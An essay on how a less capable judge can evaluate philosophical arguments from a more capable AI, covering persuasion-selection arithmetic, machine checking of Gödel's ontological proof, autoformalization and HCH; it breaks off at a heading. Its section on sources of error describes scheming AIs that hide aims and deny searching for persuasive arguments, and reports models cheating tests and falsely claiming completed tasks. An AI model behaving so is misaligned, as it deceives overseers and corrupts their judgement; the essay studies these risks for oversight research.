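# Using AI to answer philosophical questions without being argued into false answers

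## Why philosophical arguments from a more capable AI are hard to check

Conversational AI systems can set out philosophical positions, raise objections and argue for conclusions. A person or an institution may want to ask one an important philosophical question that nobody on hand can answer. They then have to decide whether to believe the reply. This is unusually hard in philosophy because a wrong argument can look as good as a right one, and no experiment or proof will show whether the argument is right.

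Suppose a city council must decide whether certain digital minds have rights. The minds are programs that talk about their plans and fears, and a local company runs thousands of them. None of the councillors has studied philosophy. They ask an AI system, which writes a forty-page argument that the programs have rights and that switching one off without cause wrongs it. The councillors look for a flaw in the argument and find none, and the AI answers every objection they raise. Should they believe the conclusion?

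The council here is the judge, meaning the person, institution or weaker AI that must decide whether to accept an argument. It lacks ground truth, an independently established correct answer that someone could score its judgement against.

### Proofs, forecasts and philosophical arguments

If the council had asked for a mathematical proof, it could have had the AI write the proof in a formal language and run it through a checking program. The program tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the check doesn't depend on how clever the author was or whether the councillors understand the proof. Few other checks are this complete. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of drawing many answers from a language model, contrasts proof checkers with programmers' unit tests, which run a piece of code without inspecting its workings and sometimes pass code that is wrong.

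Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but people can check it once they know whether the event happened. After a few hundred predictions, a forecaster has a record that anyone can score.

No experiment or later event will show whether an AI's answer about the rights of digital minds was correct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls work "conceptual research" when neither experiments nor formal methods do much to check it. In the online discussion of his essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, he explains that this definition depends on the tools available for evaluating the work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. The remaining way to evaluate conceptual research is that "humans think about it", which Carlsmith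 calls comparatively underpowered in the essay itself. He adds in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that ethics may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research.

Formal checking can still help by testing whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. A sound argument must also have true premises. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, give an example that a simple reasoning program could handle. The premises are that there could be a physical duplicate of me that is not conscious, and that if there could be, eliminative materialism (roughly, the view that mental states as we ordinarily conceive them do not exist) is false. The program concludes that eliminative materialism is false, and another program can confirm that this follows. But philosophers have disagreed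 for decades about whether such a duplicate is possible, and no rule of inference helps answer that question.

The council's forty pages might reduce to an equally short argument: whatever can suffer has rights; these programs can suffer; so these programs have rights. This looks valid, but "suffer" may change meaning between the premises. In the premise about rights, it may mean felt pain, which makes that premise plausible. In the premise about the programs, it may mean an internal state that makes a program avoid certain inputs, which engineers can measure. If the meaning shifts, the argument is invalid, and a reader can easily miss the shift over forty pages.

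Scientists also accept bad arguments, sometimes for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that science has progressed by repeated testing despite much poor individual judgement. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that biologists or geologists who see the answer early can keep gathering evidence until the doubters have to give in. Philosophers on the right side of a dispute can't force agreement this way, the commenter says, so bad philosophical ideas persist.

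### The hope that judging is easier than producing

Most plans for supervising very capable AI rely on the generation-evaluation gap, meaning that good work is easier to recognise than to produce. During AI safety researcher Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member gave the clear example of digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can verify. Leike holds that academic research is also easier to evaluate than to produce. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he claimed that evaluating alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) is much easier than generating it.

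Where the gap is too small for an unaided person, researchers hope to widen it with scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes it as training AIs to help us supervise. For example, an assistant might point the council to the page where the word "suffer" changes meaning.

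It is unclear how much of this carries over to philosophy. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. People can do some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, though few could define what makes it a picture of one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Philosophy seems to be one of these. Wei Dai observes in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* that bad philosophy, unlike a bad drawing of a hand, is not obvious at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that scalable oversight removes the problem, since a method that splits a fuzzy question into smaller ones will leave some of those fuzzy too. Splitting still helps if people judge the smaller questions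 better than the original, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often people do.

### What more computing buys

An AI system with a great deal of computing power can spend a week testing the forty pages for the council, more thoroughly than any committee of philosophers could. Clay and Ontiveros describe tools that would trace a position's consequences and look for accepted views that contradict them, or answer as a Platonist or the philosopher Philippa Foot would. A reasoning tool might take in thousands of propositions about a single doctrine and return the sets that are consistent. It could also expose an equivocation by showing that a shared term means different things in two premises. Human philosophers do all of this, but slowly, and they can keep only a few positions in mind at once.

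Objections are useful because a judge can often check one once someone has pointed it out. The absence of objections is much weaker evidence. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a description of economic theory done with AI assistance, warns that a checker that fails to find a flaw in a claim has not certified the claim, because it has only failed on the attempts it made. If the system proposing the claim and the system checking it share a mistaken assumption, the checker will miss the mistake. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay reports the same asymmetry when using language models: he can usually verify an omission that the model points out in a paper, but has no way to confirm that nothing is missing when the model finds no omissions.

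An AI can also use the same computing power to write arguments and discard the ones that fail to convince. Selection for persuasiveness means choosing arguments, or training the AI that writes them, by whether the arguments convince the judge. This favours convincing errors as well as truths. Experimenters have measured how well AI systems persuade, but selection can favour errors even without unusual rhetorical skill, as long as the judge sometimes errs.

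Suppose, for illustration, that the council accepts 90% of the arguments it reads for true conclusions and 10% of those for false ones, and that it gives each conclusion even odds before reading anything. In 200 such cases, 100 conclusions are true and 100 are false. If the AI writes a single argument in each case and shows it to the council, the council accepts 90 arguments for true conclusions and 10 for false ones. Since 90 of the 100 accepted arguments have true conclusions, accepting an argument should raise the council's confidence in its conclusion from 50% to 90%.

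Now suppose the AI drafts 30 independent arguments for the conclusion, tests them on an accurate model of the council, and shows the council one that passes. For a false conclusion, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 96%. For a true conclusion, it is practically certain that at least one passes. The council now accepts an argument in all 100 of the true cases and in about 96 of the false ones, so only about 51% of the conclusions it accepts are true. Its failure to find a fault in the argument is therefore almost no evidence that the conclusion is true.

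| Drafts behind the one argument shown | Chance that a false conclusion gets through | Belief that acceptance justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 30 | 96% | 51% |

Higher standards help less as the number of drafts grows, and writing more drafts takes little compute. If the council let through only one false argument in a thousand, 30 drafts would get a false conclusion past it about 3% of the time, and 3,000 drafts would do so 95% of the time.

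A council that does not know about the other 29 drafts will be 90% confident in the conclusion when it should be 51% confident. Telling the council about them corrects the overconfidence but leaves it roughly as uncertain as it was at the start. To learn more, it could test one draft picked at random, and a pass would justify 90% confidence. Counting how many of the 30 drafts pass would give much stronger evidence, since about 27 should pass if the conclusion is true and about 3 if it is false. Both methods depend on an honest report of what the AI wrote and discarded.

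The damage comes from fixing the conclusion in advance. If the AI instead drafts equal numbers of arguments on both sides and submits a random one of those that pass, the accepted argument is right 90% of the time, however many drafts there were. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a similar arrangement in which an AI system produces many candidate answers and a fallible checker chooses among them. Let *a* be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. With *N* independent candidates, the probability of submitting a correct answer is (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). For the council, *a* is 0.45 and *s* is 0.5. More drafts make it more likely that at least one passes, so this probability rises towards 0.9 but never exceeds it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports experiments on programming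 tasks only, but its theoretical result is that any checker with false positives imposes such a ceiling, whatever the subject.

The effect of trying many drafts depends heavily on how independent they are. Iyengar reports measurements from mathematics, in which the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in the MATH collection 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and further tries at those are wasted. False conclusions could vary in the same way. Perhaps the council's 10% error rate means that it accepts every argument for one false conclusion in ten and none for the other nine. Then 30 drafts would succeed no more often than one, and acceptance would still justify about 90% confidence in the conclusion. In an intermediate case,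 the council accepts a fifth of the false arguments on half of the topics and none on the rest. With 30 drafts, it would then accept about half of all false conclusions, and acceptance would justify about 67% confidence. Correlation of this kind limits what a search can achieve, but the council still has no protection on the topics where it has blind spots, and it does not know which those are.

Asking more judges also helps less than one might hope, because many wrong answers fool most of the judges. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 problems from MATH fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote amplifies whatever most of the judges already think, and it makes an accepted answer less trustworthy whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened with AI judges on the mathematics problems, but not on GPQA,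 a set of science questions. In another experiment Iyengar describes, producing a correct answer to a MATH problem was easier than recognising it, even though mathematics has definite answers: the candidates included the correct answer 98% of the time, but a majority vote among them picked it about 43% of the time.

The 10% won't stay the same as AI improves, either. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that wrong programs from more capable models pass the tests more often. When the checker gives a score instead of a verdict, he attributes the effect to where the pass mark is set. Someone with labelled examples could adjust the pass mark, but the council has none.

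### Three sources of error

The council can receive a convincing argument for a false conclusion for different reasons. The AI may intend to deceive. It might have an aim of its own, such as winning rights for programs like itself, and write whatever will persuade the council. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI a schemer if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A schemer would run the 30-draft search on purpose and deny having done it. What it tells the council would then differ from what it concludes for itself, and investigators can at least look for that difference.

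An AI trained to please its judge can argue persuasively for false answers without having a hidden aim. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which strengthens whatever tendencies produced the answers people approved of. If the raters cannot tell good philosophy from bad, the training rewards persuasive errors along with truths. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, since training has removed the ones they do catch. The selection in the 30-draft example has then already happened during training, before the council asks anything. Even a single draft from such a model is a product of that selection, and there is no list of discarded drafts to inspect.

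Most of the evidence that current systems have this tendency comes from work other than philosophy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports from his own experience that these systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed the task in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because there is a clear answer to whether code works.

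The AI may also be honest and wrong, perhaps because it learned from texts whose writers took some theory of mind for granted. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch this kind of error. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be hard to spot for two further reasons: AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers are not used to looking for, and systems with the same training tend to share their mistakes. They imagine ten research papers by one AI that all support the same conclusion and all rest on the same unexamined assumption. A reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. The councillors would make the same mistake if they put their question to ten copies of the AI and counted ten matching answers as independent evidence.

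Bowkis and colleagues write about AI systems that do alignment research, but most of their reasoning applies to any task where human approval is a poor guide to correctness.

### When ignoring an argument is reasonable

The council might decide to ignore the forty pages. Scott Alexander's 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends that response for many people in many situations. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rearrange ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He began to doubt his own judgment when he read other cranks. Several were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had seemed practically proven to him had to be false. He concluded that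 he was gullible about ancient history and should trust professors of archaeology, even against an argument he could not answer.

This follows the same reasoning as the 30-draft example. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence either way, and the right response is to keep your prior belief. In Alexander's case the problem is that the reader is weak in the field, while in the example it is how someone chose the argument. A council facing an AI that has searched for a winning argument should therefore keep its prior belief, as Alexander does about Velikovsky, even if the councillors are good judges of unselected arguments.

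His way out also gives the council a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It can ask the AI for the best case that the programs have no rights. If that argument also convinces the councillors, they know they have accepted at least one falsehood, and that being convinced is weak evidence on this question. If only one of the two arguments convinces them, that is some evidence for its conclusion, provided the AI worked equally hard on both.

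The policy has a drawback, which Alexander admits. Someone who ignores convincing arguments also ignores the true ones, and keeps whatever beliefs they started with. In some circles, he notes, the claim that astrology doesn't work is the one that sounds weird. People who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky, or terrorists, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can find out that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In the illustration, a council that ignores a single, unselected argument stays at even odds when it could have been right nine times in ten.

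Alexander limits his helplessness to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and in ancient history he can defer to professional historians. The council has no settled expert opinion to defer to on the rights of digital minds. If it rejects every argument, it will also reject any sound one, and the company will keep switching the programs off.

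## Machine checking of Gödel's proof of God's existence

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, hoped that people would one day settle philosophical disputes by calculation. His motto was *Calculemus*, "let us calculate". People would write their claims in a universal formal language, which he thought would let them reason about metaphysics and morals much as they do about geometry. Anyone who doubted a conclusion could work it out like a sum. If the council could check its forty pages on digital minds this way, it would no longer matter that the AI is cleverer than the councillors.

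Researchers have tried this most thoroughly on an argument for God's existence by the logician Kurt Gödel, who based it on his study of Leibniz (Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller, 2026). In 1970 Gödel showed a brief sketch of it in confidence to another logician, Dana Scott, who soon presented a slightly altered version in a seminar. Word spread, and philosophers have debated the argument ever since. In 2013 the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo began checking it with automated provers, programs that search for proofs.

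### Gödel's argument in ordinary words

Gödel starts from one undefined notion. Some properties are "positive", which roughly means that a perfect being should have them. He doesn't list these properties, but he gives rules for them. Scott's version has five, which Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, set out alongside the formulas:

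1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive. (A God-like being is one that has every positive property.)
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The fifth rule depends on two definitions. An essence of a thing is a property of the thing that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence.

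The proof first shows that a God-like being is possible. If a positive property were impossible to have, it would imply every property, including its own negation, because nothing could be a counterexample. By rule 2 its negation would then be positive too, which rule 1 forbids. So every positive property is possible to have, and by rule 3 being God-like is a positive property.

The second half of the proof goes from the possible existence of a God-like being to its necessary existence. Gödel shows that being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. By rule 5, such a being also has necessary existence. So if a God-like being exists in some possible world, one must exist in every world that is possible from the standpoint of that world. Our world is among them, provided that whenever one world is possible from the standpoint of another, the reverse also holds. A God-like being therefore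 exists in our world, and exists necessarily.

### What the provers found

The provers had no symbols for "possibly" and "necessarily", so Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo translated the argument into ordinary higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties as well as about things. They treated a sentence as something that can be true in some possible worlds and false in others, so "necessarily p" became "p is true in every world that is possible from this one". They ran the provers LEO-II and Satallax on the result, along with Nitpick, a program that looks for small imaginary situations in which a set of sentences are all true. They also rebuilt the proof step by step in two proof assistants, Coq and Isabelle, and published a fuller account in 2014.

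The provers derived every theorem in Scott's version, and Nitpick showed that its axioms are consistent by finding a situation that satisfies them all, with one world and one God-like being. The programs also showed that the only assumption the argument needs about possibility is that if one world is possible relative to another, the second is also possible relative to the first. This is weaker than S5, the logic Gödel and Scott worked in.

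Gödel's own axioms failed. His 1970 manuscript defines an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies all the thing's properties, but leaves out the clause that the thing must have the essence itself. Scott had added that clause because it seemed natural to him, without knowing that anything depended on it. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, reconstruct how the omission leads to a contradiction:

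1. Take a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. It implies every property, because it has no instances.
2. By Gödel's definition, this empty property is therefore an essence of everything.
3. A thing with necessary existence would need something to have each of its essences, including the empty one. That is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence.
4. Gödel's axioms make necessary existence positive. Since nothing can have it, it too implies every property, so the empty property is positive.
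5. The axioms also entail that the empty property is not positive.

Philosophers had discussed the argument since the early 1970s, but the contradiction went unnoticed until LEO-II found it in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), report that they took a long time to understand the prover's refutation and had to reconstruct it in Isabelle. The philosopher Robert Adams had come close. He noticed that an impossible property would count as an essence of everything, but did not point out that this made the axioms inconsistent. On a mailing list, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the fault a "minor, fixable bug". Benzmüller (2022), in the thread *Odifreddi*, replied that as far as he knew nobody had found it before the prover did. Both points seem fair. One clause repairs the argument, and earlier notes of Gödel's contain it.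 But anything follows from contradictory premises, so a prover could have certified that Gödel's axioms imply God's existence, and equally that they imply God's non-existence. A council should therefore check both that a conclusion follows from its premises and that the premises can all be true together.

Here too, a failed search does not settle whether a proof or counterexample exists. Instead of rule 3, Gödel had an axiom that two positive properties together make a positive property, with a footnote extending it to any number of them. After the repair, the provers could not show from the two-property version that a God-like being is possible. Benzmüller (2026) proved in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* that this conclusion does not follow without the footnote, so the failure was not due to a weakness of the tools, as it had seemed. His counterexample contains infinitely many individuals, one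 for each natural number. Nitpick could not have found it because it searches only finite situations, and no finite counterexample exists.

### Modal collapse

Scott's version implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, which most people would reject. If a council meeting started ten minutes late, for example, it could not have started on time. Philosophers call this modal collapse, and Jordan Howard Sobel pointed it out long before the computer work.

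To see why, suppose the meeting did start late. A God-like being then has the odd property of being such that the meeting started late. Being God-like is its essence, and a thing's essence necessarily implies all its properties, including this one. Since a God-like being exists in every possible world, the meeting started late in all of them.

The provers confirmed the collapse, and they confirmed that two amended versions avoid it. Anthony Anderson's version drops the demand that one of every property and its negation be positive. Melvin Fitting's version applies "positive" to sets of individuals instead of concepts. (The concept "tallest person in the room" picks out different people in different circumstances, while a set always has the same members.)

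| Version | Are the axioms consistent? | Does everything true become necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's 1970 manuscript | No | Yes, since everything follows |
| Scott | Yes | Yes |
| Anderson | Yes | No |
| Fitting | Yes | No |

Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted the collapse, so it isn't necessarily a refutation of his proof. A prover can show that the collapse follows from the axioms, but not whether it is a good enough reason to reject them.

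A 2026 dispute shows how much of such a disagreement calculation can settle. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and a co-author, Gomes, argued that the collapse is built into any theory in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. An ultrafilter is, roughly, a consistent set of properties that includes everything its members imply and, for every property, includes either it or its negation. Benzmüller answered with a small counterexample that has two worlds and a single being, who exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly the ones the being has there. This fits Odifreddi and Gomes's description, but it can rain in one world and not in the other, so not everything true is necessary.

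Rule 4 fails in this example, and Benzmüller proved that the rule brings the collapse back. The property "being such that it is raining" is positive in exactly those worlds where it rains, so if the same properties must be positive in every world, it must rain in all worlds or in none. He grants that Odifreddi and Gomes are right about Gödel's positive properties if "ultrafilter" means a collection that is the same in every world. The remaining dispute is over how to define "ultrafilter", which Isabelle cannot settle.

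Anthropic's Claude helped Benzmüller write the Isabelle files for this paper. Readers don't need to trust Claude for the proofs, because Isabelle's kernel, its small central program, checks every step. But the kernel would still accept a correct proof of a formula that misstated the claim in the text. Benzmüller says he reviewed every formal claim himself, and that review is the only protection against this kind of mistake.

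### One premise instead of three

Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had earlier used a prover, Prover9, on the older argument of Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian who described God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. They had a valid version with three premises. In *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), they report that Prover9 derived the conclusion from only one of them. That premise is roughly that if the greatest conceivable thing does not exist, then something greater can be conceived.

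The proof is short. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing does not exist. By the premise, we can then conceive of something greater. But nothing conceivable is greater than the greatest conceivable thing, so the greatest conceivable thing exists.

A shorter argument is easier to judge in one way, since the council would have only one premise to consider. But that premise now includes assumptions that the other premises used to supply. In the logic Oppenheimer and Zalta use, a comparison with "the greatest conceivable thing" is true only if exactly one conceivable thing fits that description. Someone who doubts this has to reject the premise, though it looks harmless. Benzmüller similarly admits that the single axiom in his most drastic simplification of Gödel's argument in effect postulates that a God-like being exists.

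### A valid proof can have the wrong meaning

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo claim only that their method partly fulfils Leibniz's hope. People still have to discuss the concepts and axioms. The computer certifies that a conclusion follows from certain formulas, but not that the formulas are true or that they mean what the author's words meant.

Benzmüller and Scott show how little the word "positive" contributes to the proof by restating the axioms for negative properties. The restated axioms imply that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists. This being has the same properties as the God-like one, because only the label has changed. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but whether the theorem is about God depends on what readers take "positive" to mean.

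A shift of meaning can be much harder to notice in moral arguments. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from a debate over abortion. The argument is that we allow contraception, and abortion, like contraception, prevents the development of a potential human being, so we should allow abortion. The first premise uses "allow" to describe current practice, while the conclusion is about what the practice ought to be.

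Their system has a language model rewrite an argument as explicit premises and a conclusion, then translate these into logic. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. On the first attempt, the model used the same symbol for "we allow" and "we should allow", and the solver classified the argument as valid. The conclusion did follow from the formulas, but the translation had lost the difference between what people permit and what they ought to permit.

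A second check caught the problem. The system translates the formulas back into English, and an AI judge compares them with the original argument. The judge objected that the conclusion had become a description of practice, and that two of the premises were so broad that they would cover abstinence. The second attempt used two symbols and needed a new premise to connect them: if abortion is like contraception in the relevant respect, and contraception is something we allow, then abortion is something we should allow. This version is also valid, and much more useful, because an opponent of abortion can see exactly which sentence to reject. But the improvement depended on an AI system's judgement about meaning.

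### Language models as translators

Gödel's argument fits on two manuscript pages, but logicians spent years on it. Nobody will put that much work into every argument an AI produces, so researchers are having language models translate arguments into formal logic, a task called autoformalization. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) surveys work on translation into first-order logic, which is simpler than the logic used to check Gödel's argument, and finds that the field still lacks a common definition of the task.

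Ryu and colleagues had a human expert check 209 translations from their system, and 207 were correct. But those translations started from premises that a model had already tidied up. Extracting the premises from someone's prose is harder, and on average about 41% of the premises in the collection they built were unstated in the original text. To measure faithfulness to the original, they had an AI judge compare pairs of reconstructions. A human expert agreed with about 89% of its decisions, so the check on meaning was less reliable than the check on translation.

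Validity is easy to achieve. Models that Ryu and colleagues simply prompted gave valid reconstructions between 39% and 81% of the time, and the full system reached 100% because it sends invalid attempts back for revision. Adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid, and Ryu and colleagues do this for arguments that were never meant to be strict deductions. An AI could do the same for a bad argument about digital minds. The council would then have a certificate that the conclusion follows, but all the doubt would be about a premise the AI had added to get the certificate.

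Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, show this happening with ethical reasoning. They collected 103 short pieces of reasoning, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal is not autonomous, so the duty to respect autonomy gives no reason against treating, and the doctor ought to treat. A language model translated each case into logic, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model revised the explanation, up to three times.

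The best combination succeeded on 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). It used GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. But success means that Isabelle accepted the final version, which may contain premises that were not in the original. For the feverish patient, the model proposed adding the premise that one ought to treat when the benefit of treatment is the primary consideration and the reason against treating no longer applies. This premise is close to the moral question itself. Farjami and colleagues say they did not test whether a person would find such additions natural.

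The choice of logic also brings in moral assumptions. GPT-4o's best result came with a logic called KD, in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted. In ordinary first-order logic, someone has to add that principle as a premise, where a reader can see it and object. Building it into the logic makes proofs easier to find, but a council reading only the list of premises would not know it had accepted the principle.

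Letting the model try again does not reliably fix errors of meaning. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on the contents of a logic textbook, and in one setting every model's pass rate fell to single digits. When models could revise their formulas using feedback from the checking software, more of the formulas compiled, but no more of them passed. The software can detect a misplaced bracket but not a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. If models struggle with definitions from a logic textbook, the council should be wary of their translation of "suffering".

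Translating answers into formulas can still expose contradictions when nobody knows the right answer. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes doing this with models' answers to moral questions. One question is about honesty towards a mother with late-stage dementia. Both of the model's answers make the right choice depend on several considerations, and the translation uses a single symbol for "motivations and consequences". Whether a program finds a conflict between two such answers therefore depends on how finely the translator divides up those considerations. Other researchers leave arguments in ordinary language and have people judge small steps one by one.

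### Impossibility proofs in moral philosophy

Some philosophical results need little translation because philosophers first stated them formally. In 2000 Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every theory in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist, must accept at least one conclusion that most people find counterintuitive. A proof like this starts from principles that each look reasonable and shows that they can't all be true, but it doesn't show which one to give up.

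One proposal is to have AI systems look for more of these proofs. The mathematics is often not very hard, but it is difficult to find a set of principles whose conflict would teach us something, and an AI can try far more combinations than a person can. A judge can also evaluate the results more easily than usual, because a program can check the proof and the principles are short enough to read.

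An early, informal trial produced little. Three sessions with Claude each yielded a proof. The first showed that being uncertain between moral theories does not avoid Arrhenius's result, which the person running the trial found somewhat interesting but already obvious. In the second, the conclusion came entirely from one of the definitions, and the third was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. A reader then noticed that the first proof introduced an axiom it never used. Three quick attempts are little evidence of what a longer search would find, but a proof checker would not have flagged any of these weaknesses.

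In mathematics, people already accept the axioms behind a machine-checked theorem, so anyone who has confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim can accept the theorem. A council with an equally well-checked impossibility proof about digital minds would still have to choose which principle to drop. The AI could influence that choice by searching through many valid proofs that would all pass the checker, and showing the council only those in which the rights of digital minds look easiest, or hardest, to give up.

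## HCH and Ought's experiments in splitting arguments among many judges

The council could leave the forty pages in ordinary English and divide them among many readers, each of whom judges one small step. No reader would have to follow the whole argument or be as clever as the AI that wrote it. Researchers call this decomposition, or factored cognition. It rests on the hypothesis that people can do hard thinking by dividing it into small pieces and judging each one separately. Much of the theory comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Ought, a research non-profit, tested the idea on people.

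### From indirect normativity to HCH

Christiano began with the problem of giving an AI a goal when nobody can write down everything people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers proposals that describe a way of finding the right values instead of listing them. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) makes one such proposal precise. A simulated person has enormous resources and as much time to think as they want, and the AI's goal is whatever that person eventually decides on. The simulated person does the philosophical work, so the AI's builders never need to know what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Wei Dai calls this approach black-box metaphilosophical AI. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions,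 but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

In January 2016 Christiano described a different idealised thinker, made up of many copies of one person, which he called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a republication of that post, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this his best way so far of stating precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be, though he said it had plenty of problems.

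One of them, raised by the commenter cousin_it, is that more than one set of answers may fit the definition. For example, if Hugh always asks his copy the question he was asked and repeats the reply, any answer will fit. This problem goes away if the tree of copies has a bottom row, where each copy must answer without help.

### A question about copies, two levels down

Suppose a machine records every detail of Anna's body, destroys it, and builds a perfect copy on Mars. Is the person on Mars Anna? Hugh has fifteen minutes, which is not enough, so he sends two sub-questions to copies of himself, and they send out smaller ones:

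- What makes someone today the same person as someone yesterday?
  - Would Anna survive losing all her memories?
  - Would Anna survive if doctors gradually replaced every cell in her body?
- What follows if the machine builds two copies of Anna?
  - If each copy is Anna, are the copies the same person as each other?
  - Can two people in different places be the same person?
  - Does either copy have a better claim to be Anna?

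The helpers on the bottom row answer yes to both questions about survival. The copy above them reports that a person can survive without the same memories or the same matter, as long as the body's life is unbroken. On the other branch, the answers are yes, no and no. The copy there reasons that the two can't both be Anna and that nothing favours one over the other, so neither is Anna. It concludes that being exactly like Anna is not enough to be her. Hugh combines the two reports and concludes that the person on Mars is probably someone else.

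Every answer here is sensible, but the conclusion also depends on which questions Hugh and his copies asked. Nobody asked whether a single copy could be Anna as long as she has no rival. Someone who thinks so can accept all five bottom answers and still say that Anna is alive on Mars.

### Training an AI to approximate the tree

Nobody can hire an endless supply of Hughs. Christiano proposed to approximate the tree by training an AI in rounds, a method called amplification:

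1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI, which take the sub-questions.
2. Trainers teach a new AI to give the answers that this team gave, without the team.
3. The new AI takes over as the helper, and the process repeats.

Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. The AI researcher Rohin Shah notes that if each member can ask two sub-questions, a hundred rounds approximate an organisation with 2^100 members, though he expects the approximation to be poor.

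Christiano compared amplification to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. AlphaGo searches through possible moves to improve on its first guess, and a network then learns to make the improved guess straight away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that Go's rules determine who won. Without such rules, a program that trained on its own improved guesses would have only its own evaluations to show whether it was getting better. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious limit, because he thinks people will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has little time.

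For philosophy, much depends on whether he is right about convergence. Wei Dai points out that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem can still reach very different conclusions.

### What Ought found

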